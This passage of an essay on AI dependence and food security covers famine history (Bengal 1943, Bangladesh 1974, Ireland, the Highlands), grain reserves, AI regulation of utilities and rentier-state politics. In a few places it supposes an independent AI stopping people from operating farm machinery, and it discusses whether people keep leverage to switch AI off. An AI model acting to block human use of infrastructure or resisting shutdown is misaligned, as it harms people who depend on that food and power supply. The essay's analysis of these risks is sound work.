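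But they grew very little of its grain. Russians still ate bread and pasta made from wheat that large farms produced with tractors and fuel. Many rural households also got animal feed and ploughing from those farms. The standard Soviet garden plot measured 600 square metres. At the yields of the time, about 10 tonnes a hectare, a plot planted only with potatoes would produce 600 kilograms, or some 460,000 kilocalories. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, the amount aid agencies use to plan rations, that would feed one person for 220 days or a family of three for 73.

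The plots also did not mainly help the people who most needed them. Simon Clarke and colleagues found in *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (2000) that the poorest households in Russian cities were less likely than others to grow food. Gardening takes land, transport, tools and time, so people without property may have neither a wage nor this fallback.

Cuba had to change its whole farming system when its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. Until 1990 it had exchanged sugar for Soviet oil, grain, fertiliser and machinery on generous terms. After the collapse, farmers replaced tractors with oxen, and people in Havana planted vegetables on empty lots. The epidemiologist Manuel Franco and colleagues estimated in 2007 that average food intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day to 1,863 at the worst point. More than 50,000 people developed nerve damage that impaired their sight or sensation, which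 doctors linked to poor diet. Supplies recovered in the late 1990s.

Cuba avoided famine with the help of a state ration and continued food imports. The new farming methods eventually fed people, but they took years to develop, and people went hungry right away. A country that trained oxen and planted gardens only after its AI-run farms had stopped would face the same delay.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024), written partly by researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), estimates how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if the world lost its electricity and the industry that depends on it. In the first year, when farmers could still ration stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% lower than today. Some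 European yields would fall by up to 75%, because farms there use so much fertiliser and machinery, while most African countries would lose much less.

If the world's whole food supply fell by 35% to 48%, it would drop from 3,016 kilocalories per person per day to between about 1,570 and 1,960. That is too little to feed everyone, though people could close much of the gap by eating grain that now goes to animals. The model covers yields but not transport, so getting the harvest to cities without much fuel would be a further problem.

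Losing AI would be far less severe than losing electricity, as long as people could still start the tractors and power stations. If the machines no longer worked without AI, or an independent AI stopped people from using them, the ALLFED estimates would be more accurate.

### How many days a reserve would last

Reserves give people time to switch to another way of producing food. Switzerland requires private companies to hold stocks of cereals, rice, sugar, cooking oil and other staples, which cover about three to four months of normal demand. It also keeps reserves of fuel and fertiliser, which matter as much as the food if a shortage outlasts the food stocks, because farmers need them for the next harvest.

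Norway closed its grain reserve in 2003 and began to rebuild it in 2024. It plans to have 82,500 tonnes by 2029, which the government describes as enough for three months. The figure depends on what else people are eating. A kilogram of wheat contains about 3,400 kilocalories and Norway has about 5.6 million people, so

*energy in the reserve = 82,500,000 kg × 3,400 = 280 billion kcal*

*daily need = 5,600,000 × 2,100 = 11.8 billion kcal*

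*days of food = 280 ÷ 11.8 = 24*

If Norwegians had nothing else to eat, the full reserve would therefore last 24 days, or about 19 if millers discarded the bran to make white flour. The government's estimate is three months because it assumes that people will keep eating a normal amount of bread alongside other food. The table shows how long the reserve lasts when fishing, farming and imports still supply part of what people need.

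| Share of food that still arrives | Days the reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24 |
| 25% | 32 |
| 50% | 48 |
| 75% | 95 |

Even a weak fallback is therefore valuable. If people could produce and deliver half of their food by hand, the reserve would last twice as long. But 95 days is still shorter than the time between sowing and harvesting wheat in Norway, so after a failure in early spring, the reserve could run out before the next harvest.

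A grain reserve is also of little use unless someone can unload the silos, mill the grain, bake the bread and get it to shops. If the same AI handles all of that, a full silo won't help much when that AI fails. For this reason, Norway and Switzerland also advise households to keep about a week's food at home. A family can eat that without relying on a distributor, though the poorest may be unable to afford the extra food.

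### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the AI so that a trained person can override or stop it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

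The category leaves out farming, food processing and supermarket ordering, which are not on the infrastructure list. A program that only forecasts electricity demand may also fall outside the category because it isn't a safety component. Being able to stop an AI does not ensure that a utility can supply power afterwards. The act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require a utility to show that it can operate without AI.

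Another EU law, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, partly fills the gap. It requires energy companies and larger food producers, processors and distributors to plan for backups, recovery and continued operation after an incident. But a company could comply by keeping a second copy of the same software, which would not help if the software itself were the problem.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to have a safe way to carry on if the AI fails. It also warns that staff may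 lose manual skills as they rely on AI, and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

State regulators have begun by finding out which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electricity companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The companies must list their AI systems twice a year and say what kind of model each one uses (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The companies use AI for inspections, power cuts and customer service. In Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel have asked for similar reports (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*). Regulators could use such lists to see where dependence was growing,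 but not to tell whether people could manage without the systems.

### How to tell whether a fallback is real

Sienicki and Sienicki name six things that determine whether people can interrupt an AI system in practice. They give no method for scoring them, but each suggests something an operator could demonstrate. The table applies them to a food distributor whose ordering runs on AI.

| Condition | What the distributor would have to demonstrate |
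|---|---|
| People can see what the system is doing | Staff notice a bad set of orders before the lorries leave |
| They can find the source | They can tell which model or data feed produced the orders |
| Someone has authority to act | A manager on duty can stop the system without waiting for the supplier |
| They can isolate it | Other software keeps working once the AI is off |
| The service does not depend on it too heavily | Most deliveries continue that day |
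| An independent fallback exists | Staff can order and deliver food with tools that don't share the AI's software or data |

The last condition is easy to fake. American grid operators must test a backup for their main control centre every year by running it for at least two continuous hours. This is one of the few binding rules of its kind, and it shows that regulators can demand a demonstration as well as a plan. But the backup centre may use the same software as the main one, and two hours is short compared with the three weeks UNFI needed.

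In a harder test, the operator would switch the AI off for several days in a busy season, with whichever staff happened to be on duty. It would publish how much food or power reached customers each day and repeat the test every year. If deliveries fell to 60% of normal one year and 40% the next, the fallback would be getting worse, even if the written plan had not changed. Testing could start in small regions, with the AI ready to take over again if people were in danger.

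The results would also show how much leverage people still had. A threat to stop the machines is believable only if the people making it can eat until the other side gives way. A country that could deliver half its food by hand and had a 24-day reserve could hold out for about seven weeks.

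## Whether famines come from a lack of food or a lack of access to it

Scholars have argued for forty years over whether famines begin when food runs out or when people lose the means to get it. Much of the argument concerns the Bengal famine of 1943.

Bengal, now divided between India and Bangladesh, was then a province of British India with about 60 million people. In March 1942 Japan captured Rangoon, which ended rice imports from Burma. In October a cyclone and floods struck Bengal, and a fungus then spread through the rice. The winter crop, which normally supplied almost three quarters of Bengal's rice, was 17% below the average of the previous four years. An official commission estimated that the famine killed about 1.5 million people and concluded that the main cause was a serious shortage of rice. Sen applied the commission's method to the death records and got about 3 million deaths.

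### What a day's wage bought

Sen also used the commission's crop figures to argue against its conclusion. He added the winter crop of 1942 to the smaller crops of 1943 and net imports. The total was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% above 1941, when there had been no famine. He then counted wheat as well as rice, allowed for population growth, and left out the extra grain that arrived at the end of 1943, too late for many of the starving. Even with these adjustments, Bengal had about 7% more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941.

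The food exchange rate, however, had collapsed. Sen took the monthly earnings of unskilled labourers from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district and compared them with the local price of rice.

| | Day's wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Seers a day's wage bought | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 38 |
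| January 1943 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 70 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 79 |

In December 1941 a day's wage bought enough rice for about four people. In May 1943 it bought enough for one, so a labourer who ate properly had nothing left for his family. His wage had risen by about a third, but rice cost more than five times as much. By November 1942, before the damaged winter crop reached the market, a day's wage already bought less than half as much rice. This supports Sen's view that the trouble began with demand, although traders who had seen the storm damage in October also had reason to expect a shortage and raise their prices.

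Other people who sold goods or services to buy food fared no better. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut in Birbhum bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941, partly because hungry villagers stopped paying barbers. Fishermen suffered because the price of fish fell relative to rice, and because the army had the larger boats removed from much of the delta so that Japanese troops could not use them.

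Peasants and sharecroppers, who grew rice, did much better than farm labourers. Just after the famine, a survey of five villages in Faridpur, a district in the east, found that 52% of farm labourers' families had become destitute and 40% had been wiped out. Among peasants and sharecroppers, the figures were 18% and 6%.

### Who got the food

Sen called the Bengal famine of 1943 a boom famine. Bengal had many war factories and military building sites, and the government paid for much of the work by printing money. People earning war wages could pay more for rice, which pushed up its price. Farmers and traders held on to their stocks because they expected the price to keep rising, and neighbouring provinces banned exports of grain. Farm labourers' wages were still set by custom from decades of stable prices, and did not catch up with the price of rice.

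The government protected the workers it needed. From August 1942 it helped employers' associations in Calcutta supply grain shops for their members' staff. These schemes came to cover 790,000 employees, and similar ones covered another 300,000 who worked for the government, the railways, the port and the city. More than a million workers and their families therefore had a guarantee against starvation. In March 1943, after attempts to buy at controlled prices had failed, the government began paying market prices for rice in the countryside to feed the city. Rural prices rose sharply, which made rice harder for villagers to afford.

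Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, and by October the city had at least 100,000 sick and destitute people. Relief organisations collected 3,363 bodies that month. The relief kitchens all served their meal at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. Some people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding. At the end of October the government decided to remove the destitute from the city.

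The guarantees are good evidence that people are provided for while someone needs them. Bengal had so many farm labourers that it harvested its largest rice crop on record in 1943, even as they died in greater numbers than any other group. Because their deaths barely reduced output, the state had little economic reason to save them. But most peasants survived because they had their own rice, whether or not the war effort needed them.

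### The case for a real shortage

The economic historian Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, argues that Bengal really was short of food. Even in a normal year, its rice provided about a pound a day per adult man, or less than 2,000 kilocalories, and imports added little. This made it dangerous for Bengal to lose an amount of food that a richer province could have done without.

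Official searches in 1943 found little evidence that hoarders had caused the famine by withholding a large surplus. In June, the government sent 30,000 temporary workers to help village committees count stocks. They recorded just over 300,000 tons, about 12 days' supply for the province, and regarded almost none of it as surplus. In July, the authorities prosecuted 622 people for hoarding or overcharging, but only 43 of the cases involved rice. In August, 2,850 officers spent two days searching Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. They found practically no illegal hoards in Calcutta.

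Prices after the famine also count against the hoarding theory. When a good crop came in at the end of 1943, anyone with hidden rice would have rushed to sell it, and the price should have collapsed. It fell only to about its level of two years earlier, after allowing for inflation. Ó Gráda also points out that nearly a quarter of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. Even middling peasants had to sell, which is hard to explain if those who grew rice had plenty.

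Very little food reached Bengal from outside. The Indian government had planned to send it 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. In *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943*, Jungkow and Anderson (2024) list the trade barriers between provinces among the neglected aspects of the famine. The British war cabinet insisted that hoarding was the problem. In July 1943 it offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it refused to divert ships to carry more before the next harvest. Ó Gráda concludes that the famine resulted from wartime priorities, because Britain could have made up the shortfall and chose not to.

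His regional evidence partly supports Sen. The crop fell most in the west, but nearly two thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, so local crop losses did not predict where people died. The east normally had to bring in rice, and that trade had broken down. Black-market rice reached 40 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in Calcutta and 80 in parts of the east.

Researchers have since reconstructed soil moisture during past Indian famines. The South China Morning Post's *Churchill’s real Darkest Hour* reports that they found Bengal's soil was wetter than normal in 1943 and blamed the famine entirely on policy. Their result rules out drought, which nobody in the Bengal dispute relies on as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out cyclones, floods or fungus, which can ruin a crop in wet soil.

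### Bowbrick's attack and Sen's reply

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick (1986), in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, accused Sen of misrepresenting his sources more than 30 times. His most damaging criticism is of the crop data. Local officials judged by eye how far each area's planting and yield differed from normal, and their superiors adjusted the results. Nobody took a sample survey of Bengal's rice until after the famine. When statisticians compared official crop estimates with proper surveys, the survey results ranged from 47% to 153% of the official figure. With errors that large, nobody can say whether the winter crop of 1942 was 11% larger than that of 1940 or 20% smaller.

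Sen's total also leaves out rice stored from earlier years, because no one had measured it. The commission believed that these stocks were unusually low at the start of 1943. Sen responded by averaging the supply over two- and three-year periods and found no sign of a long decline, though his averages use the same crop estimates.

Bowbrick also argued that Sen's account is arithmetically impossible, because no group could eat enough extra food to starve millions of others. Whether he is right depends on how many people went short. Suppose everyone ate the same amount before the famine, and a share *s* of them then lost half their food. If the total supply fell by a fraction *d*, the extra amount eaten by each of the others would be

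*extra = (0.5 × s − d) / (1 − s)*

| Share of people who lose half their food | Extra eaten by everyone else if supply is unchanged | Extra eaten by everyone else if supply falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 30% | 21% | 14% |

If the food supply fell by 5%, as in Sen's figures, a tenth of the population, or about six million people, could have lost half their food while everyone else ate as before. Bowbrick's objection is stronger if a third of Bengal was starving, because the rest would then have had to eat, waste or store far more than usual.

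The size of the shortage also determines what could have saved people. If supply was down 5%, equal sharing would have left people hungry, but few would have starved. In February 1943, however, a minister in Bengal estimated the year's rice supply at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. If he was right, equal shares would have given a grown man no more than about 1,500 kilocalories a day from rice, and only large imports could have prevented a disaster.

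Sen replied that Bowbrick had confused a decline, which compares this year's supply with earlier years, with a shortage, which compares supply with demand. A boom can therefore create a shortage without any decline. Elahi (2023), in *FAD*, quotes the exchange and finds Sen inconsistent, because Sen first defined food availability decline as a sharp, sudden fall and later described it as a fall over time. But Sen's distinction does not depend on how fast supply falls. It also applies to a future in which firms run by AI bid for land and energy, where people could go short even if the harvest had not fallen.

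The two sides draw opposite lessons from the government's failure. Sen thought officials estimated the food supply fairly well but had the wrong theory of famine, because they tracked the total supply and ignored wages. *Boat denial policy*, a page on Bowbrick's website, argues that Bengal's government already believed there was enough food and blamed its distribution. By its account, the government thereby tested Sen's diagnosis and remedies, and three million people died. Ó Gráda's evidence confirms that ministers kept assuring the public, under wartime press censorship, that there was enough rice.

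But Bengal's officials did not do what Sen later recommended. He wanted public works and other ways of giving the poor purchasing power, backed by a large public stock of food, which he wrote was needed to end a famine whatever its cause. Bengal never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide work and relief, and its governor explained that he did not have enough food for the rations the law required. Sen and his critics therefore agree that Bengal should have received more grain, but disagree about whether officials could have seen the famine coming by watching the total food supply.

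### Bangladesh in 1974

Sen found better evidence in a famine in the same region thirty years later. Floods covered much of northern Bangladesh between June and September 1974, and the price of rice doubled in three months in the worst-hit districts. At the peak, free kitchens fed 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. The government counted 26,000 deaths, but the economist Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated about a million by January 1975.

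Yet Bangladesh had more grain per person in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. The table compares the three districts that researchers chose as famine districts with the three where grain per person had fallen most.

| District | Grain per person, 1973 to 1974 | Rice a day's wage bought, June to October 1974 | People fed at the kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangpur | +10% | −58% | 17% |
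| Mymensingh | +11% | −70% | 12% |
| Sylhet | +3% | −58% | 8% |
| Barisal | −14% | −51% | 7% |
| Comilla | −8% | −34% | 4% |
| Patuakhali | −35% | −40% | 4% |

Wages explain the pattern much better than the grain supply does. The floods ruined seedlings for a crop that farmers would not harvest until winter, so the loss had not yet reduced the supply. But labourers lost their work at once, and traders raised prices because they expected a poor harvest. The economist Martin Ravallion later found that the traders had raised prices too far because they overestimated the flood damage.

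Owning property protected people here too. Four fifths of the households in the kitchens had less than half an acre of land, and these households were 165 times as likely to end up there as households with five acres or more.

This evidence has weaknesses. The number of people fed depends partly on where the government opened kitchens, and across all 19 districts, the fall in wages predicts the need for relief only weakly (the rank correlation is 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match). The annual totals also hide a fall in imports that left the government with too little grain to give away, even though the country had enough. Bangladesh imported 105,000 tons of grain in September and October 1974, compared with 550,000 in the same months of 1973. It had run short of foreign currency, and the United States threatened to withhold food aid until it stopped selling jute to Cuba. By the time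 Bangladesh agreed and the aid resumed, the worst of the famine was largely over.

### What people died of

Starvation in Bengal was worst in the summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked in December, when cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading among weakened people.

Alex de Waal gave disease an even larger role in *Famine That Kills* (1989), his study of the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, western Sudan. He estimated that roughly 100,000 more people died than in normal times. Most were young children, and the main causes were measles, diarrhoea and malaria. Poorer households did not lose noticeably more members than richer ones. Death rates depended more on where people were, and were highest where displaced families had crowded around dirty water. Many families had also chosen to go hungry to keep their animals and seed for the next year.

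De Waal's finding does not fit Bengal well, since labourers' families in Faridpur died out far more often than peasants' families. Poverty may matter more when one occupation loses its income than when drought affects almost everyone. But Darfur shows that restoring people's access to food may not be enough to save them, because they also need clean water, vaccines and a way to stay at home. If AI ran a country's water supply, a failure in that supply could kill people who still had food.

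### Supply, access and politics

The development researcher Stephen Devereux argues that no single theory covers every famine. *The New Famines* (2007), which he co-wrote, gives more weight to the failure of governments and donors to respond. Some famines begin with a shortage of food, as when drought destroys crops and herds across a region. Others begin with a loss of access to it, as in Bangladesh, or with politics. Before Malawi's famine of 2002, the government sold almost all of its grain reserve, and foreign donors were slow to help. An army can also cause a famine by force.

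These causes can follow one another. In Bengal, storms and the loss of Burmese rice reduced a supply that was already barely sufficient, the war boom priced labourers out of what remained, and the war cabinet declined to replace the lost supply. I think the evidence is too poor to measure how much each cause contributed, but any one of them could have turned hardship into famine once the others were in place.

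Whether free trade in food relieves a famine depends on the wider economy. A reviewer of Sen's book in the London Review of Books explained that in a boom famine, high prices draw food in, so free trade saves lives. In a slump famine, people have lost their incomes, and food may leave for places where buyers can pay, as it left Wollo in 1973 and Ireland in the 1840s. An economy run by AI could have a boom and a slump at once, with owners and data centres spending heavily while workers lost their wages. Free trade would then move food from the workers' towns to the owners' towns.

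### Whether access could fail in a rich economy

Bengal and Bangladesh were poor and had little food to spare, but the world as a whole now has plenty, so a modest fall in supply need not starve anyone. Both famines also involved a sudden rise in food prices, whereas AI might make food cheaper. Wages may fall over years, which would give governments more time to respond than there was in Bengal. Sen warned that his simple formula of wages and food prices would be grossly misleading for an industrial economy, where people also have assets and buy goods with long supply chains.

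Households in a rich country also differ widely in the share of income they spend on food. American households spend an average of about 11% of their after-tax income on food, according to the US Department of Agriculture, but the poorest fifth spend about a third. If the amount of food their incomes could buy fell by the same proportion as it did for a Birbhum labourer, the average household would have to spend almost half its income to eat as it does now, and the poorest fifth would need more than their whole income. They could survive for a time on flour, rice and beans, which cost far less than an ordinary American diet, but someone with no income could not buy even those.

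During the 2008 recession, the share of American households that could not always afford enough food rose from 11.1% in 2007 to 14.6% in 2008, although the country had ample food. Food prices also rose that year, so lost jobs do not explain all of the increase. Starvation remained very rare. The number of people receiving food stamps, a federal benefit for buying groceries, rose from about 26 million in 2007 to more than 47 million in 2013. People's access to food weakened as their wages fell, and their legal right to food stamps made up much of the difference.

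If hunger rose sharply in a country with AI-run farms, four measurements would help to show whether access or supply was failing.

| Measurement | If access is failing | If supply is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Food available per person | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Who goes hungry | Mainly people who have lost wages or benefits | Most groups, including many people with money |
| Stocks of food | Normal or growing | Running down |
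| Effect of giving hungry people cash | They eat more and prices barely change | Prices rise and other people eat less |

The cash payment is the most informative of these because it changes access to food without changing the supply. A government could try it in a few towns and compare them with similar towns that received nothing. In Bengal, cash without imports would probably have raised the price of rice and shifted some of the hunger to other people.

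Governments could also look for warning signs before anyone starves. They could publish how much basic food a day's pay buys in each occupation, counting people without work as earning nothing, because an average over only the employed would miss the people in most danger. They could also track distress sales. Bengali families sold their land, and Americans might sell cars, tools or homes to pay for groceries. The United States has made access to food harder to track, because in 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would stop publishing its yearly report on households that cannot afford enough food.

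## What happened to people whose labour was no longer wanted

War workers in Bengal had guaranteed food during the famine, which fits the view that people eat only while someone needs or fears them. But the famine was short, and farmers went on hiring labourers afterwards. Ireland and the Scottish Highlands in the nineteenth century are a longer test of this view, because many landowners there came to prefer cattle or sheep to small tenants. Some people also eat well although few others need their work, such as citizens of some oil states and pensioners in rich democracies.

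### Irish tenants and the quarter-acre rule

Potato blight reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845 and destroyed nearly all of the next year's crop. The poorest third of the population ate almost nothing but potatoes, four to five kilograms a day for a man. About a million people died, or one in eight, according to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*. Most labourers also lost their wages, because farmers paid them in potatoes. In *The Next World and the New World*, Ó Gráda (2018) quotes a witness who told Parliament that farmers had nothing to replace this "Potato Currency".

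In 1847 the British government showed that it could feed people in Ireland who had lost their livelihoods. It first hired as many as 700,000 people on public works, at wages too low to keep their families alive. By the summer its soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, more than a third of the population, and deaths fell sharply. In August it closed most of the kitchens, expecting a good harvest and fearing that free food would corrupt those who received it.

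A law of June 1847 moved the whole cost of relief to Irish ratepayers. Landlords had to pay all of the local poor tax on holdings valued at £4 or less, according to University College Cork's *The Great Irish Famine*. At a tax of five shillings in the pound, or 25%, a landlord with 50 tenants on £4 holdings would owe £50 a year, even if none of them could pay rent. If he evicted them all and demolished their houses, he could let the land as one large farm to a tenant who paid rent and shared the tax.

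The same law contained the Gregory clause, named after the landlord and politician William Gregory. It denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, about 1,000 square metres, until they gave up the excess. A family with two acres and no potatoes had to choose between relief and the land it needed for the next crop. Ó Murchadha's *Poor Law Amendment Act of 1847 and the Gregory Clause* describes how landlords exploited the rule. Many refused to take back part of a holding and demanded all of it, including the house. Others had the house pulled down while the family was at the workhouse asking for relief. Some tenants kept their land and starved, because giving it up did not guarantee them a meal. The *Poor Relief (Ireland) Act, 1862* relaxed the rule by letting people with more land receive relief, but only inside a workhouse.

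Irish landlords evicted at least 100,000 families, or about half a million people, according to police and court records described in RTÉ's *That diabolical system*. Including the many others who left under pressure without a court order, the total was probably between two thirds and three quarters of a million. In County Clare, landlords permanently expelled one person in ten between 1849 and 1854, according to Ó Murchadha's *Famine Clearances*. The share of Irish holdings under five acres fell from 45% in 1841 to 15% in 1851, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Life in 1916 Ireland* (2016).

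Few tenants resisted. Protest had been widespread earlier in the famine, but by the time the mass evictions began in late 1847, many of the organisers were in jail or dead, and people who might have caused trouble for their landlords had become too hungry to do it.

Cattle replaced much of Ireland's crop farming, but mostly after the famine. The area under crops fell from 1.3 million hectares in 1847 to 700,000 in 1915, while cattle numbers rose from 2.8 million in 1855 to more than 4 million. Turner's *Labour and the working of the land* describes two competing explanations. Farmers may have turned to cattle because the famine left too few labourers to grow crops, or beef may have become more profitable than grain, so that farmers needed fewer labourers and people left.

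Prices do not explain why the clearances began when they did. In 1846 wheat cost 31% more than in 1840 and beef only 4% more, so grain had become the better product to sell. By 1876 the reverse was true, with wheat 21% cheaper than in 1840 and beef 61% more expensive. O'Rourke tested in *Did the Great Irish Famine Matter?* whether price changes would have reduced the demand for farm labour even without the famine, and concluded that they would not.

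Some landlords had wanted to switch to livestock for years, and the writer Colm Tóibín points out that the Gregory clause gave them the opportunity. Ireland's exports of live cattle had already doubled between the early 1820s and 1835, and doubled again by the height of the famine. But other landlords expelled so many people that their fields lay empty for lack of tenants, and labourers who survived could bargain for higher pay. The work of the Irish poor therefore still had value, but many lost their homes because the law made landlords pay to feed them and also let landlords get rid of them.

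### Sheep and people in the Scottish Highlands

In the Scottish Highlands, people lost their value to landlords before the worst expulsions began. Clan chiefs had once promised their followers secure land in return for rent and military service. After the government crushed the last Jacobite rising in 1746, chiefs no longer needed private armies and increasingly treated land as a source of income (Devine 1987).

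Sheep brought in money and needed few people, since one shepherd could look after about 600. The county of Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, enough to employ about 217 shepherds. The sheep farmers wanted the low ground where people lived and grew crops, because their flocks needed it to survive the winter. Most small tenants in the Highlands had no lease, so a landlord could remove them with a simple court order. Between about 1810 and 1825, the Sutherland estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people to the coast.

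At first, landlords still wanted the labour of the people they moved. They gave these tenants coastal plots where it was almost impossible to live by farming alone, according to Historic Environment Scotland's *The Highland Clearances* (2025). The tenants had to fish or make kelp, a seaweed ash sold to soap and glass makers. Kelp employed 25,000 to 30,000 people by 1815. Landlords feared losing these workers, and the government feared losing army recruits. In 1803 Parliament set new standards for passenger ships, but the real aim was to make emigration too expensive, according to a review of one of Devine's later books in the London Review of Books.

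Highland landlords discouraged people from leaving while their work making kelp was profitable. Kelp prices fell after 1815, the industry later collapsed, and landlords began expelling people who had become a burden. By the 1840s they were telling tenants to choose between eviction alone and eviction with a paid passage to North America or Australia. About 16,000 people left with help from landlords or charities between 1846 and 1856. James Matheson, who had grown rich selling opium in China, told more than 2,300 people on the island of Lewis to emigrate or starve. The Highland case supports the theory better than the Irish case does.

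The Scottish Highlands escaped mass starvation when blight ruined the potato crop in three quarters of Highland parishes in 1846, though some people died of disease. The Free Church of Scotland and city charities raised £210,000, enough to give a man a pound of meal a day and a woman half a pound, often in return for work on roads and piers. The Sutherland estate spent £18,000 on relief. Ó Gráda adds that Scotland was richer than Ireland, depended less on potatoes and had fewer indebted landlords.

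Evicted Highlanders could also look for other employers. In 1824 a new owner in Morvern, on the west coast, evicted 135 people to make room for sheep, and they found work in the mills of Glasgow. If AI replaced human work everywhere, people who lost their jobs could not find work elsewhere.

Small farmers in both countries eventually won secure land. From 1879 the Irish Land League organised boycotts and resistance to evictions. Parliament then created courts to set fair rents and later helped tenants buy their farms, and by 1916 almost two thirds of Irish holdings belonged to their occupiers. Irish tenants had leverage because they could refuse to pay rent. Highland crofters had much less that their landlords wanted, yet they won the right to stay on their land in 1886, two years after many of them gained the vote. Devine partly credits public sympathy. The crofters' success counts against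 the theory, though it did not help those who had already left.

### Why horses are a poor comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses, and Mohseni uses the same example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work.

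The comparison with horses is weak because horses had no property, votes or means to organise. Much of the decline in their numbers came from owners breeding fewer of them, which has no equivalent for people who choose whether to have children. The number of horses in America also recovered later. An industry estimate put it at about 9 million in 2005, with most used for riding, showing and racing. Owners fed these horses because they enjoyed having them, so even horses did not depend entirely on being needed for work.

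### Oil and democracy

Oil is a closer comparison to AI, because a small workforce can produce a large income for a government. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for countries, such as Iran, that received large regular payments from abroad for their oil. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. A government that lives on oil does not have to tax its citizens heavily, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also use the income to reward the army and other powerful groups. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly.

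Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The link also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence for three causes: low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for democracy, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did not bring the education and new kinds of work that growth brings elsewhere.

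Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records that in some cases went back to 1800. If oil hindered democracy, a country should have become less democratic as it came to rely on oil, or less democratic relative to similar countries without it. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

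Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that a single test covering two centuries misses a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry and received the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after about 1980, but not before.

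The reply does not fully answer the objection, because the period since 1980 is short and many of the oil states in it are neighbours with similar histories. But it identifies who receives the income as a factor that matters for AI. It also concerns dictatorships that stayed in place rather than democracies that collapsed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about AI income in countries whose rulers are already unaccountable.

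### Voice and provision in the Gulf

These studies measure political voice, meaning people's ability to choose and remove their government, and not whether people have enough to eat. The Gulf monarchies have given their citizens little political voice but have provided for them generously. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, schooling, water and electricity, but they can't vote their ruler out. Kuwait went further towards democracy, with an elected parliament that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

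Fear of revolt may explain some of this generosity. In January 2011, days after protesters had driven out Tunisia's president, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free staple foods for 14 months. Officially, the gift marked national anniversaries. Over the next two months, as protests spread, Saudi Arabia promised its citizens about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. If these payments were meant to prevent revolt, they fit the theory, because citizens could still threaten their rulers. But generosity or a wish to share the nation's wealth could also have led to the payments, and we can't tell the motive from the timing alone.

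Oil income does not guarantee that a government will provide for its people either. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s. Yet Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that more than half of its people had no safe drinking water nearby, and that this share had not improved since 1995. Like the Gulf's rulers, the country's ruler did not need most people's work, but he did far less for his people than they did for theirs.

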